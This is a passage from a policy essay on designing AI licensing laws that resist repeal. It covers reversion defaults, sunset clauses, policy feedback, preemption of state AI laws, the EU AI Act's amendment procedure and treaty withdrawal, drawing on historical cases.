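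Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) uses case studies to examine why some reforms last. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, at the end of 1984. By then airlines had rebuilt their networks around hub airports and new companies had entered the market, so restoring the old system would have been very disruptive. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did not last nearly as well. It cut tax rates in exchange for fewer deductions, but few people organized to defend the deal, and later Congresses raised the top rate and added new tax breaks. Patashnik concluded that a reform lasts if it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and leads people to invest in the new one.

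His argument also applies to repeal, which is awkward for supporters of AI licensing. If a majority repealed the Example Act, developers would build data centers and plan products on the assumption that they needed no license, and the agency's experts would take other jobs. After a few years, the repeal might be harder to reverse than the Act had been to pass.

### What happens if nobody acts

A reversion rule determines the legal position if a law lapses or is repealed. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that this rule can affect a vote even if it never takes effect.

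Romer and Rosenthal considered a school board that wants as large a budget as possible and needs voters' approval. Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend $10 million, and the budget falls to $4 million if the proposal fails. If the voter dislikes spending too much and too little equally, any budget from $4 million to $16 million is at least as good as the fallback, so the board can ask for $16 million. With a fallback of $8 million, it could get only $12 million. In general, if the voter wants m and the fallback is a lower amount r, the board can get up to 2m − r. They tested the idea on school budgets in Oregon, where state law set the fallback, and found that districts with a lower fallback tended to spend more.

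The same reasoning can show which default best protects AI licensing. Suppose strictness runs from 0, where developers are free to train anything, to 10, a total ban on frontier training, and the current licensing rules are at 6. A hostile committee chair wants 0 and decides which bill reaches the floor, where members can only accept or reject it. The table gives the lowest strictness the chair can get, depending on what the deciding member wants.

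| Position if no bill passes | Deciding member wants 6 | Deciding member wants 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are free (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Current rules continue (6) | 6 | 2 |
| Total ban (10) | 2 | 0 |

If developers are free by default, the chair blocks every bill. If the default is a total ban, the chair has to offer something, but the deciding member will accept very weak rules to avoid the ban. The middle default protects the law best in both cases. Real legislatures are more complicated because members can often propose amendments and a president can veto the result. Still, the table suggests that the harshest default is not necessarily the safest.

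### Two versions of the Example Act

The first clause of the Example Act forbids large training runs without a license, and the clause does not depend on whether an agency exists to grant one. Abolishing the agency should therefore leave the ban in force. But a developer could argue that a legislature that closes the only office granting licenses must have meant to end the requirement. Drafters could settle the matter with one of two wordings:

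- **Lapsing version:** No one may train a model using more than 10^26 operations without a license, for as long as an agency is able to grant one.
- **Standing version:** No one may train a model using more than 10^26 operations without a license, whether or not any agency is able to grant one.

The wording changes what a hostile majority gets for its trouble.

| What the majority does | Lapsing version | Standing version |
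|---|---|---|
| Abolishes the agency | Developers may train freely | Nobody can lawfully start a new run without an existing license |
| Cuts the agency's staff by 90 percent | Applications wait, unless a court finds the agency unable to act | Applications wait |
| Tells prosecutors to ignore violations | Developers train with little risk | Developers train at the risk of later prosecution |
| Repeals the first clause | Developers may train freely | Developers may train freely |

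Under the standing version, developers have a reason to defend the agency's budget. Companies in other industries that need official approval behave this way. Drug manufacturers have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and they regularly lobby Congress to renew the fees because without reviewers they could not get new drugs approved. On a smaller scale, the Treasury bureau that approves beer labels closed for weeks during the government shutdown that began in December 2018, and brewers had to wait for it to reopen before they could ship new beers to other states.

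Under the standing version, a license should cover only one training run or expire after a year. If it lasted indefinitely and covered any number of runs, abolishing the agency would free existing license holders from supervision and shut out every competitor without a license, so the license holders might well ask for abolition.

The ban also needs someone willing to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law days before it took effect in January 2025. President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. Apple and Google, which faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, still kept the app out of their stores for almost four weeks, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no liability.

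A majority can also leave a prohibition in the statute but block funding to enforce it. Since 2014, Congress has used budget bills to bar the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana programs, although marijuana has remained illegal under federal law.

Above all, the standing version can't stop a majority that is willing to repeal the ban as well as the agency. A bill repealing the first and fourth clauses together needs no more votes than one repealing the fourth alone. In the US Senate, though, defunding the agency and lifting the ban may follow different procedures. A hostile majority of 51 could cut the agency's money through budget reconciliation, but would normally need 60 votes to lift the ban. Under the standing version, cutting the money would leave the ban in place, so it would be pointless, at least for anyone who wants developers to be free.

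### A pause until the agency exists

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar default in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) would permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could disempower humanity. It would also pause work on other advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one.

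A president who dislikes a new agency can usually weaken it by leaving its posts empty. Under this bill, empty posts would prolong the pause, so AI companies would want the president to fill them. But a president friendly to the companies could staff the department with opponents of regulation and have them issue short, undemanding rules. The House bill also requires the department's secretary to adjust the compute threshold every year, and a secretary who raised it far enough would exempt most developers without Congress's approval. The default therefore protects the safeguards against neglect but does little to stop officials from deliberately doing the required work badly.

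Requiring a department to be "fully staffed" is also risky for the sponsors, because large departments almost always have vacancies and a court that read the words literally might never let the pause end. The law would then fall in the bottom row of the strictness table, where legislators who would have accepted licensing become willing to vote for repeal.

Once the pause ended, developers would have to submit their plans before starting development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that a developer of advanced AI would also have to get a federal charter and let regulators inspect its models and premises and question its employees. If a later Congress abolished the department after the pause, the approval requirement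 would presumably still block new public releases. It is less clear what would stop a company that already had a charter from training a more powerful model for its own use.

The permanent ban does not wait for the department, but someone has to decide which systems it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers only to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Some models already on sale might meet the wider description. A ban that covered those models, which millions of people use, would face far more opposition than a ban on systems nobody has built.

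The penalties are severe enough to make companies cautious even if the current administration seemed unlikely to prosecute. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Scripps News reports that companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction. The penalties would also give developers a strong reason to seek repeal.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and both versions will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. The Standard reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to make a pause and a ban its top priority on the first day of the next Congress. But the Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before models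 are released, so a veto is likely.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would keep a moratorium on data centers in place until Congress enacted AI safeguards. People who dislike data centers for other reasons, such as their electricity use, would then have an incentive to vote against any safeguards that would end the moratorium.

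S. 2938, which congress.wiki reproduces, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced AI system unless they complied with their duties under the bill, and would set up an evaluation program in the Energy Department. If Congress later closed the program, developers could argue that they had no duties left to breach. The authorities could reply that nobody may deploy a system that the program has not evaluated. A sentence in the bill stating what happens if the program closes would avoid a lawsuit over this.

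### Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

An ordinary statute stays in force until a majority votes to repeal it. A sunset clause puts a safety law at a serious disadvantage, because its supporters must assemble a majority to renew it before it expires.

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004, 52 senators voted to extend the ban, but the extension was an amendment to a larger bill that then failed. The ban expired that September, and no member of Congress had to vote to make the weapons legal again.

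A law can lapse even if almost nobody opposes it. Until July 2023, the Department of Homeland Security inspected about 3,200 facilities holding chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program. The Senate had other business and was about to leave for its summer break, so when Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote, the program expired. Two years later, it still had not been renewed. If the law had contained no expiry date, Paul would have needed a majority in both chambers to end it.

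Sunset clauses are less dangerous to laws with organized beneficiaries. The tax cuts Congress passed in 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2010, but taxpayers would have noticed an increase at once. Congress extended the cuts for two years and then made most of them permanent. AI licensing, like the gun and chemical laws, would mainly protect people who would never know it had helped them.

A sunset clause may still be worth accepting to get a law passed, since it reassures legislators who doubt that the rules will remain suitable. The expiry date would be better placed on the details, or on any clause that makes repeal harder, than on the license requirement. For example, a rule that the legislature must vote twice to repeal the Example Act could end after six years, while the Act itself would stay in force as an ordinary statute. This would fit the earlier calculation, in which protection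 made sense for a law's first years but became harder to justify later.

A scheduled review requires an official to examine a law by a certain date but leaves the law in force if nobody acts, so it puts the law at much less risk than a sunset clause does. Officials can ignore the findings, but a review would be harder to neglect if the law changed automatically unless they intervened. The Example Act's threshold could halve every January unless the agency published reasons for a different figure. If the compute needed for a given capability also halved each year, the threshold would keep pace without anyone acting.

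But a threshold that keeps falling automatically would eventually cover models that are no longer unusual, and an agency that neglected to act would then be banning ordinary business. Opponents could reasonably campaign against such a rule. The law could reduce that risk by limiting how far the threshold may fall without a deliberate decision, perhaps to a tenth of its original value.

### How laws acquire defenders: Australia's carbon price

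Political scientists call a law's effect on later politics "policy feedback". People whose money, jobs or plans come to depend on a law may defend it, but its costs may also unite its opponents. Two Australian climate laws from the same period show both possibilities.

Julia Gillard's Labor government began charging several hundred large emitters for their carbon dioxide in July 2012, at A$23 a tonne. The Treasury expected this to cost the average household A$9.90 a week, slightly less than the average of A$10.10 a week that the government offered in tax cuts and higher benefits. But people saw the price in their electricity bills, and few connected it with their tax cut.

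Tony Abbott, the leader of the conservative opposition, won the election of September 2013 after promising to repeal what he called the carbon tax. The Senate voted for repeal by 39 to 32 in July 2014, after new senators had taken their seats. Abbott had also promised to keep the tax cuts and pension increases, so households lost nothing from repeal and the law had no large group of beneficiaries to protect it.

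Labor had tried to give businesses a stake in the law as well. The law treated emissions permits as personal property, which might have let their owners claim compensation for repeal. But the permit price was fixed for the first three years, and companies could not save permits bought at that price. Valuable long-term permits would have become common only once full trading began in 2015, and Parliament repealed the law in 2014.

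The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, which the same Labor government created in 2012, lends public money to projects such as solar farms and efficient buildings. Abbott wanted to abolish it too, but the Senate rejected his bills, and the corporation is still lending. Its A$10 billion came in five yearly payments, credited to its account automatically by law. Closing it would have saved the government little because it expected to earn a return, and its borrowers could point to actual projects. When the new treasurer asked it to stop lending, its board replied that the law required it to continue.

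The corporation also survived partly by luck. Clive Palmer, a mining businessman whose small party held crucial Senate votes, decided in June 2014 to support repealing the carbon price but not abolishing the corporation, and he could have decided otherwise. The government could also weaken the corporation without Parliament amending the law. In 2015 it used its power to direct the corporation's investments to steer it away from wind farms, until a new prime minister reversed the policy.

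### The attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act had many more beneficiaries. By 2017 roughly 20 million Americans had gained health insurance, most of them after its main provisions took effect in 2014. Thirty-one states, several with Republican governors, had used the law to extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Hospitals had fewer patients who could not pay.

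Republicans passed a bill repealing much of the Affordable Care Act in 2015, when they knew President Obama would veto it. In 2017 they controlled Congress and the presidency, so a repeal bill that passed would have become law. The House passed one by 217 to 213. In July the Senate rejected even a narrow version by 51 to 49, after the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would leave 16 million more people without insurance by 2026. Three Republicans voted no, two of whom, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain, had voted for the 2015 bill.

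The vote was close, and McCain also objected to the hurried procedure, so the beneficiaries alone do not explain why repeal failed. The same Congress did remove parts of the law that had few supporters. It cut the penalty for going without insurance and abolished the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which the law had created to restrain the growth of Medicare spending.

Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board is especially relevant to AI licensing because the law that created it used both a protective default and a kind of entrenchment. If the board failed to propose savings when the law required them, the secretary of health had to do so instead. The law also included a special procedure for ending the board, which was available only in 2017 and required three-fifths of the members of each chamber. No president ever appointed anyone to the board, and spending grew too slowly to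 trigger its duties. In February 2018 Congress ignored the special procedure and abolished the board in an ordinary budget act, which hardly anyone outside Congress noticed. The House vote was 240 to 186, 21 short of three-fifths of its membership.

### Who would defend an AI law?

An AI licensing law looks more like the carbon price than like health insurance, because it would impose visible costs on perhaps a dozen companies and spread its benefits across everyone. The political scientist James Q. Wilson observed in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that such laws sometimes pass, usually after a scandal or disaster, when a skilled campaigner can mobilize people who would otherwise ignore the issue. Public attention often fades afterward, while the companies stay interested.

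Several groups might defend the law in the public's place, starting with developers. Suppose that a developer spends $20 million on secure facilities and record-keeping to qualify for a license, and then $5 million a year to comply. Before it has spent anything, repeal would save it $25 million in the first year. Afterward, repeal would save only $5 million a year, because the $20 million has already been spent. Past spending therefore weakens the developer's reason to seek repeal, but the developer will defend the law only if the license is worth more than $5 million a year to it, for example because customers trust licensed models or because the requirement keeps out competitors.

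Auditors would have a reason to oppose repeal because they would lose business. If twelve developers each paid $5 million for a yearly audit, the market would be worth $60 million a year. That would be enough to support a few specialist firms and a trade association, but it is little compared with the developers' resources. The American accounting profession is much larger, and it did not stop Congress in 2010 from permanently exempting smaller public companies from one of the outside audits that a 2002 law had required. AI auditors would also want more audits, whether or not the audits made anyone safer.

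Insurers could be more useful allies, because they lose money when an accident happens, not only when a law is repealed. If the Example Act required developers to insure against the harm their models cause, insurers would want reliable audits to help them set prices. But insurers can also refuse to cover a risk they do not understand. In late 2025 several insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. The largest catastrophes would also cost more than any insurer could pay, so premiums would not fully reflect them.

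Some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already spoken up by endorsing the Sanders and Casar bill, the Los Angeles Times reports. A licensing law would lead developers to hire more safety and compliance staff, whose jobs and influence would depend partly on the law. These staff would know better than any outsider what repeal would change, but their employers could order them to stay out of the debate.

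Legislators could deliberately create more beneficiaries. License fees might pay to protect hospitals' computer systems against AI-assisted attacks, which would give every hospital a reason to care about the law. But as the Australian tax cuts show, a hostile majority could repeal the license requirement and keep paying the hospitals from ordinary taxes, and the hospitals would not complain. A benefit protects a clause only if it can't continue without that clause. Published audits would fit this condition better. If hospitals, banks and insurers came to rely on them when choosing a model, repealing the audit requirement would take away something that a government could not easily replace with money.

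### Is support from incumbents worth having?

The biggest developers would be the most powerful defenders of an AI law, and some of them might welcome it. A company that can easily afford a license gains if a smaller rival cannot. Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, similarly supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its rivals called the bill the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after the company's leading brand, because it restricted advertising and made it harder to introduce new products. Cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 could stay on sale without the approval that new ones needed.

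The tobacco law has lasted, and the agency has used it to keep many new products off the market. But the law left the most dangerous existing products on sale, which was presumably part of its appeal to the company that sold most of them. An AI law that exempted existing models, or gave current developers permanent licenses, would win support in the same way and leave a similar gap.

Support from incumbents is also unreliable, because the barriers to entry that win their support also give critics a good argument against the law. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to become major airlines and approved none. Most established airlines opposed deregulation in 1978, but Congress deregulated them anyway, partly because protecting them had made flying so expensive.

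Some barrier to entry could improve safety, because an agency can watch five developers more closely than fifty, and developers with fewer rivals may feel less pressure to release a model before testing it. But five very large companies can put more pressure on the agency, and the government may come to depend on them too much to refuse them a license. They would probably also defend the law only at its current strictness, because a developer that supports licensing to keep rivals out would have no reason to support a lower threshold or a harder audit for itself.

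Supporters of the Example Act could reasonably accept an incumbent's help if the Act gave a license to any developer that met the safety conditions, charged smaller companies lower fees, and made every license holder reapply for each major training run. A large company might still gain from such a law because it had more experience with the process. If it demanded a permanent license for its support, the legislature should refuse, even if the law were then repealed sooner. A permanent license would take away the agency's power to refuse that company another training run, and providing that power is the law's main purpose.

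## More than one lawmaker: states, the European Union and treaties

Only one legislature has passed the Example Act, and a majority there can repeal it. If several legislatures impose the same duty, a company that does business in all their jurisdictions must comply until the last one repeals it. For example, once New York's RAISE Act takes effect, a developer that operates in both New York and California will still have to publish a safety framework even if California repeals SB 53.

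However, a duty survives repeal in one jurisdiction only if another jurisdiction also imposes it. Illinois is the only state whose frontier AI law requires yearly outside audits, so a repeal there would end that duty even if California and New York kept their laws.

The duty also has to apply where the model is offered rather than where it is trained. If Illinois passed the Example Act, whose first clause covers training, a developer could comply by training in Indiana. If the clause instead forbade anyone to offer a large model in Illinois without a license for the training run, training in another state would not avoid the requirement.

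"The Brussels Effect" (2012), by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, explains why companies often follow one market's strict rules everywhere. The market has to be too large to abandon, and its regulators have to be willing and able to enforce strict rules on customers who will not move away. Making separate versions also has to cost more than following the strict rule everywhere. This last condition fits frontier training well but chatbot features badly, because a developer usually trains one very expensive model for all its customers, while a company can switch off a chatbot feature for users in one state.

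To see how much protection extra laws add, suppose three states have the same law, and each has a 30 percent chance of repealing it within ten years. If the repeals are independent, the chance that all three states repeal it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that Congress overrides all three laws at once, the chance that no law remains rises to about 22 percent. Ten more states with the same law would barely reduce that chance. Adding one law outside Congress's reach instead, such as the EU's, would cut it to about 7 percent, even if that law also had a 30 percent chance of repeal.

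These invented figures are optimistic because real repeals are not independent. The same companies lobby every legislature, and most American frontier laws use the same 10^26 threshold, so they will become outdated together. States also copy one another when they weaken their laws. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that the Texas AI act began in December 2024 as a bill much like Colorado's, but Texas passed a narrower version, and Colorado later replaced its own act.

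### How Congress can end many state laws at once

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, describes three forms. Congress can say in a statute that it displaces state law. It can regulate a whole field, such as nuclear safety, so thoroughly that states have no room to regulate. Or a federal law can conflict with a state law so that nobody can obey both. Courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless its purpose was clear.

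A federal law can displace a state law that Congress never had in mind. New York's Climate Change Superfund Act sought $75 billion from energy producers. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reported in September that a federal court had struck the act down because the Clean Air Act provides the exclusive framework for regulating air pollution that crosses state lines. A broad federal AI law might similarly displace state safeguards without mentioning them, unless Congress wrote that they survive.

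A state law that many other states have copied can also depend on a single federal permission. The Clean Air Act lets California set car standards stricter than federal ones if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver, and lets other states adopt California's standards. Eleven states had adopted California's rule phasing out new gasoline-only cars by 2035. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel the waiver, with a Senate vote of only 51 to 44, although the Senate parliamentarian had advised that the procedure did not apply to waivers. California sued, but the vote had already blocked the rule in every state that used it.

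Federal law also ranks above state constitutions and voter initiatives. An ordinary act of Congress could therefore preempt a California initiative statute that the state's legislature could not amend or repeal.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget reconciliation bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans turned this moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money, which the parliamentarian allowed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise between two Republican senators had collapsed the night before and the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, then voted to remove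 it.

President Trump tried another route on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365. According to its full text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order directed officials to:

- form a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court;
- publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and deny the states that have them certain broadband funds;
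- consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws while it receives the money;
- consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws;
- explain when federal consumer protection law displaces state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs;
- draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

None of this voids a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties. An executive order is not on that list, and it can displace state law only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power.

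The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Police had not told certain Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate, so the International Court of Justice required the United States to reconsider their cases, and President George W. Bush told state courts to do so. Texas refused, and the Court held that the president's memorandum did not override the state's rules. Executive Order 14365 is even less likely to override state law, since it doesn't claim to, and its request for a bill suggests that its drafters knew they needed Congress. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president cannot "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

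Federal pressure can still work without legal force. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been the only cause. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce it. The order's grant conditions could also leave a law that has already passed with little effect.

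The Federal Trade Commission's statement was due in March 2026, but the commission did not vote on a draft until July 1. The FTC (2026) then asked for comments on a theory that a law like Colorado's AI Act, which supposedly forces companies to distort their models' answers, is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." Colorado had replaced that act seven weeks earlier, as Sequeira (2026) also notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

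The theory has other problems. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. Jung argues that the commission would have to make a formal rule, under unusually demanding procedures, before it could displace any state law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone. Even if the commission were right, its theory concerns a model's answers to users, and a law that requires an audit does not make a model deceive anyone. By late November the statement was still a proposal.

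Congress could displace state AI laws, which the president and the commission probably cannot do. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized," and the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three. In exchange, the draft would have created federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and independent verification, and protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

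Critics objected to both the freeze and its length. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that AI companies would use the clause in court against many kinds of state measures. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a December panel, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). But the expiry date would have favored the states, because displaced state laws normally stay on the books and would have become enforceable again after three years unless Congress voted to extend the freeze.

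The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, has a narrower preemption clause with no expiry date. Under section 9(b), no state may adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Other provisions preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for people who use or deploy AI, protections for minors, and rules on what state governments buy.

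The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan made clear that the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws that states have already passed. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives also defines the audit area broadly, to include any requirement that a developer obtain "registration, accreditation, or other approval" before training or releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. A state version of the Example Act would therefore lose its license, its register and its audits, even though the federal bill does not create a license of its own.

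On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would turn section 9(b) into floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

### One audit duty under a ceiling and under a floor

A federal floor overrides only weaker state rules, while a federal ceiling also overrides stricter ones. The federal minimum wage, for example, is a floor. Congress has left it at $7.25 an hour since 2009, and about thirty states have set higher minimums.

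An AI example is the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. The table shows which audit a developer would face if a state had a different rule.

| State rule | Under a ceiling | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every two years | Yearly federal audit | Yearly federal audit |
| Audit every six months | Yearly federal audit | Audit every six months |
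| Audit every two years that also judges whether the framework is adequate | Yearly federal audit | Disputed |

The difference between a ceiling and a floor grows if a later majority turns against audits. If Congress repealed the federal audit duty but kept the clause on state laws, a ceiling would leave no developer in the country required to undergo an audit and no state able to require one, while a floor would let the six-monthly state audit continue. The Under Secretary could achieve nearly the same result as repeal, without Congress, by raising the federal thresholds until they cover almost nobody.

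Section 9(b) would leave a gap in audit coverage even before anyone changed the law, because it shields all AI developers from state duties while the federal audit requirement applies only to large ones. A frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would need an audit under the Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act would remove that requirement without imposing a federal one, because the developer's spending would fall below the act's $1 billion threshold.

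The ceiling would still let state attorneys general opt in to receive the audit reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A hostile US attorney general therefore could not suspend enforcement on their own.

A floor is hard to draft because somebody has to decide whether a requirement like the rarer but deeper audit in the table's last row is "more protective." Congress could avoid the question by keeping any state duty that a developer can meet along with the federal one. The developer in the last row would then undergo both audits. Butler similarly argued at the December panel that a strong federal law could leave direct conflicts to the ordinary rules of preemption.

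A majority in a later Congress could still turn a floor into a ceiling by ordinary statute, subject to the Senate's 60-vote rule. The question is hypothetical for now, because none of the three panelists expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. States may move sooner, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues.

### What it takes to change the EU AI Act

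The European Union is the higher legislature for its 27 member states, but nothing comparable stands above it. To weaken or repeal the AI Act, its institutions must pass another law, normally as follows:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the change. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, may ask for a proposal, but the Commission can decline if it gives reasons.
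2. The Parliament adopts its position by a majority of the votes cast.
3. The Council approves the same text by a qualified majority (at least 15 governments with 65 percent of the population).
4. If the Parliament and the Council disagree, each gets a second reading, and a joint committee then tries to write a compromise. The proposal fails if they cannot agree on one.

The Commission also has some control over the content, because the Council needs unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes.

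If opponents of AI regulation won a German election, they would gain Germany's vote in the Council but no seats in the European Parliament, which is elected separately. Germany has just under a fifth of the EU's population, and changing the AI Act would also require the support of at least 14 other governments. Four governments can block a change if they represent more than 35 percent of the population, so France, Italy, Spain and Poland could together keep the Act in force.

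A single government also cannot undermine the rules on general-purpose models by defunding its national regulator, because the Commission enforces those rules itself. But this leaves the rules vulnerable to the Commission, which may open few investigations and can change the threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers granted by the AI Act. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. An objection takes a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. Opponents of a higher threshold must therefore assemble a majority, whereas opponents of repeal need only block a new law.

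The EU can complete the ordinary legislative procedure, as it did when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in 2026. The procedure protects the Act against a change of mind in one country, but not against one shared by most of Europe.

A country can also leave the European Union, as the United Kingdom did in January 2020 after giving notice in March 2017. If a government left to escape the AI Act, its developers would no longer have to follow the Act at home, but they would still have to follow it when they offered models in the remaining member states.

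### Treaties

Countries without a common legislature can promise one another to keep a law. Suppose ten countries sign a treaty requiring each to license training runs above 10^26 operations. A later majority in one of them could still repeal its licensing statute, but doing so would break a promise to nine other governments, which might retaliate or release their own developers from the same duty.

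How well a treaty protects a law from repeal depends partly on the treaty's exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a country leave in the way the treaty provides, or with every party's consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, a country generally may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, in which case the country must give twelve months' notice. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which does not require licensing, lets a party leave about three months after giving notice.

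A treaty's rank in domestic law matters too. France's constitution places treaties above statutes, so French judges can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with one. In the United States the two rank equally, and the later one prevails if they conflict. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), importers of sugar from the Dominican Republic argued that an 1867 treaty exempted them from a tariff that Congress had imposed afterward. The Supreme Court enforced the tariff and left any complaint about the treaty to the two governments.

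American courts probably could not enforce an AI licensing treaty directly. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín* that many treaties have no force in domestic courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and a licensing treaty would need such a law to create the agency and the penalties. If Congress later repealed that law, developers could train without licenses, and the United States would be in breach of a treaty to which it was still a party.

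The president may also be able to end the treaty without Congress. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, but it does not specify who may end one. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would end its defense treaty with Taiwan, using a clause that allowed withdrawal on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices considered the dispute a political question that courts should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell thought it premature because Congress as a body had not challenged the president. The case did not establish that presidents may withdraw alone, but it left them free to do so in practice.

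The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a fair test of how durable such a commitment is. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 to limit defenses against nuclear missiles, and the Senate approved it by 88 to 2. Either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. President George W. Bush, who wanted a wider missile defense, gave notice on December 13, 2001. The treaty ended six months later without a vote in Congress, and workers broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska within days. Thirty-two House members sued over the withdrawal, but a federal judge dismissed their case.

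The treaty lasted thirty years, and it was still constraining the United States in October 2001, when the Pentagon postponed missile-tracking tests that might have violated it. But once a president wanted to leave, the support of 88 senators kept it in force for only six more months. The consequences were also milder than the treaty's defenders had feared. Russia responded by abandoning START II, another arms treaty, which had never taken effect.

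An AI treaty with the same exit clause might be even weaker. A president could call a rival country's new model an extraordinary event, and a developer could use the six months to prepare its next training run. But if Congress had passed the Example Act to carry out the treaty, the developer would still need a license after withdrawal, until Congress repealed that requirement.

Congress can try to restrict withdrawal from treaties. In 2023 it barred the president from leaving NATO without either the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. No court has tested that law, and a later Congress could repeal it. Similar wording in an AI treaty's implementing act would at least give anyone challenging a withdrawal a stronger case than Goldwater's, because the president would be acting against a statute.

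### Conflicting duties, relocation and accountability

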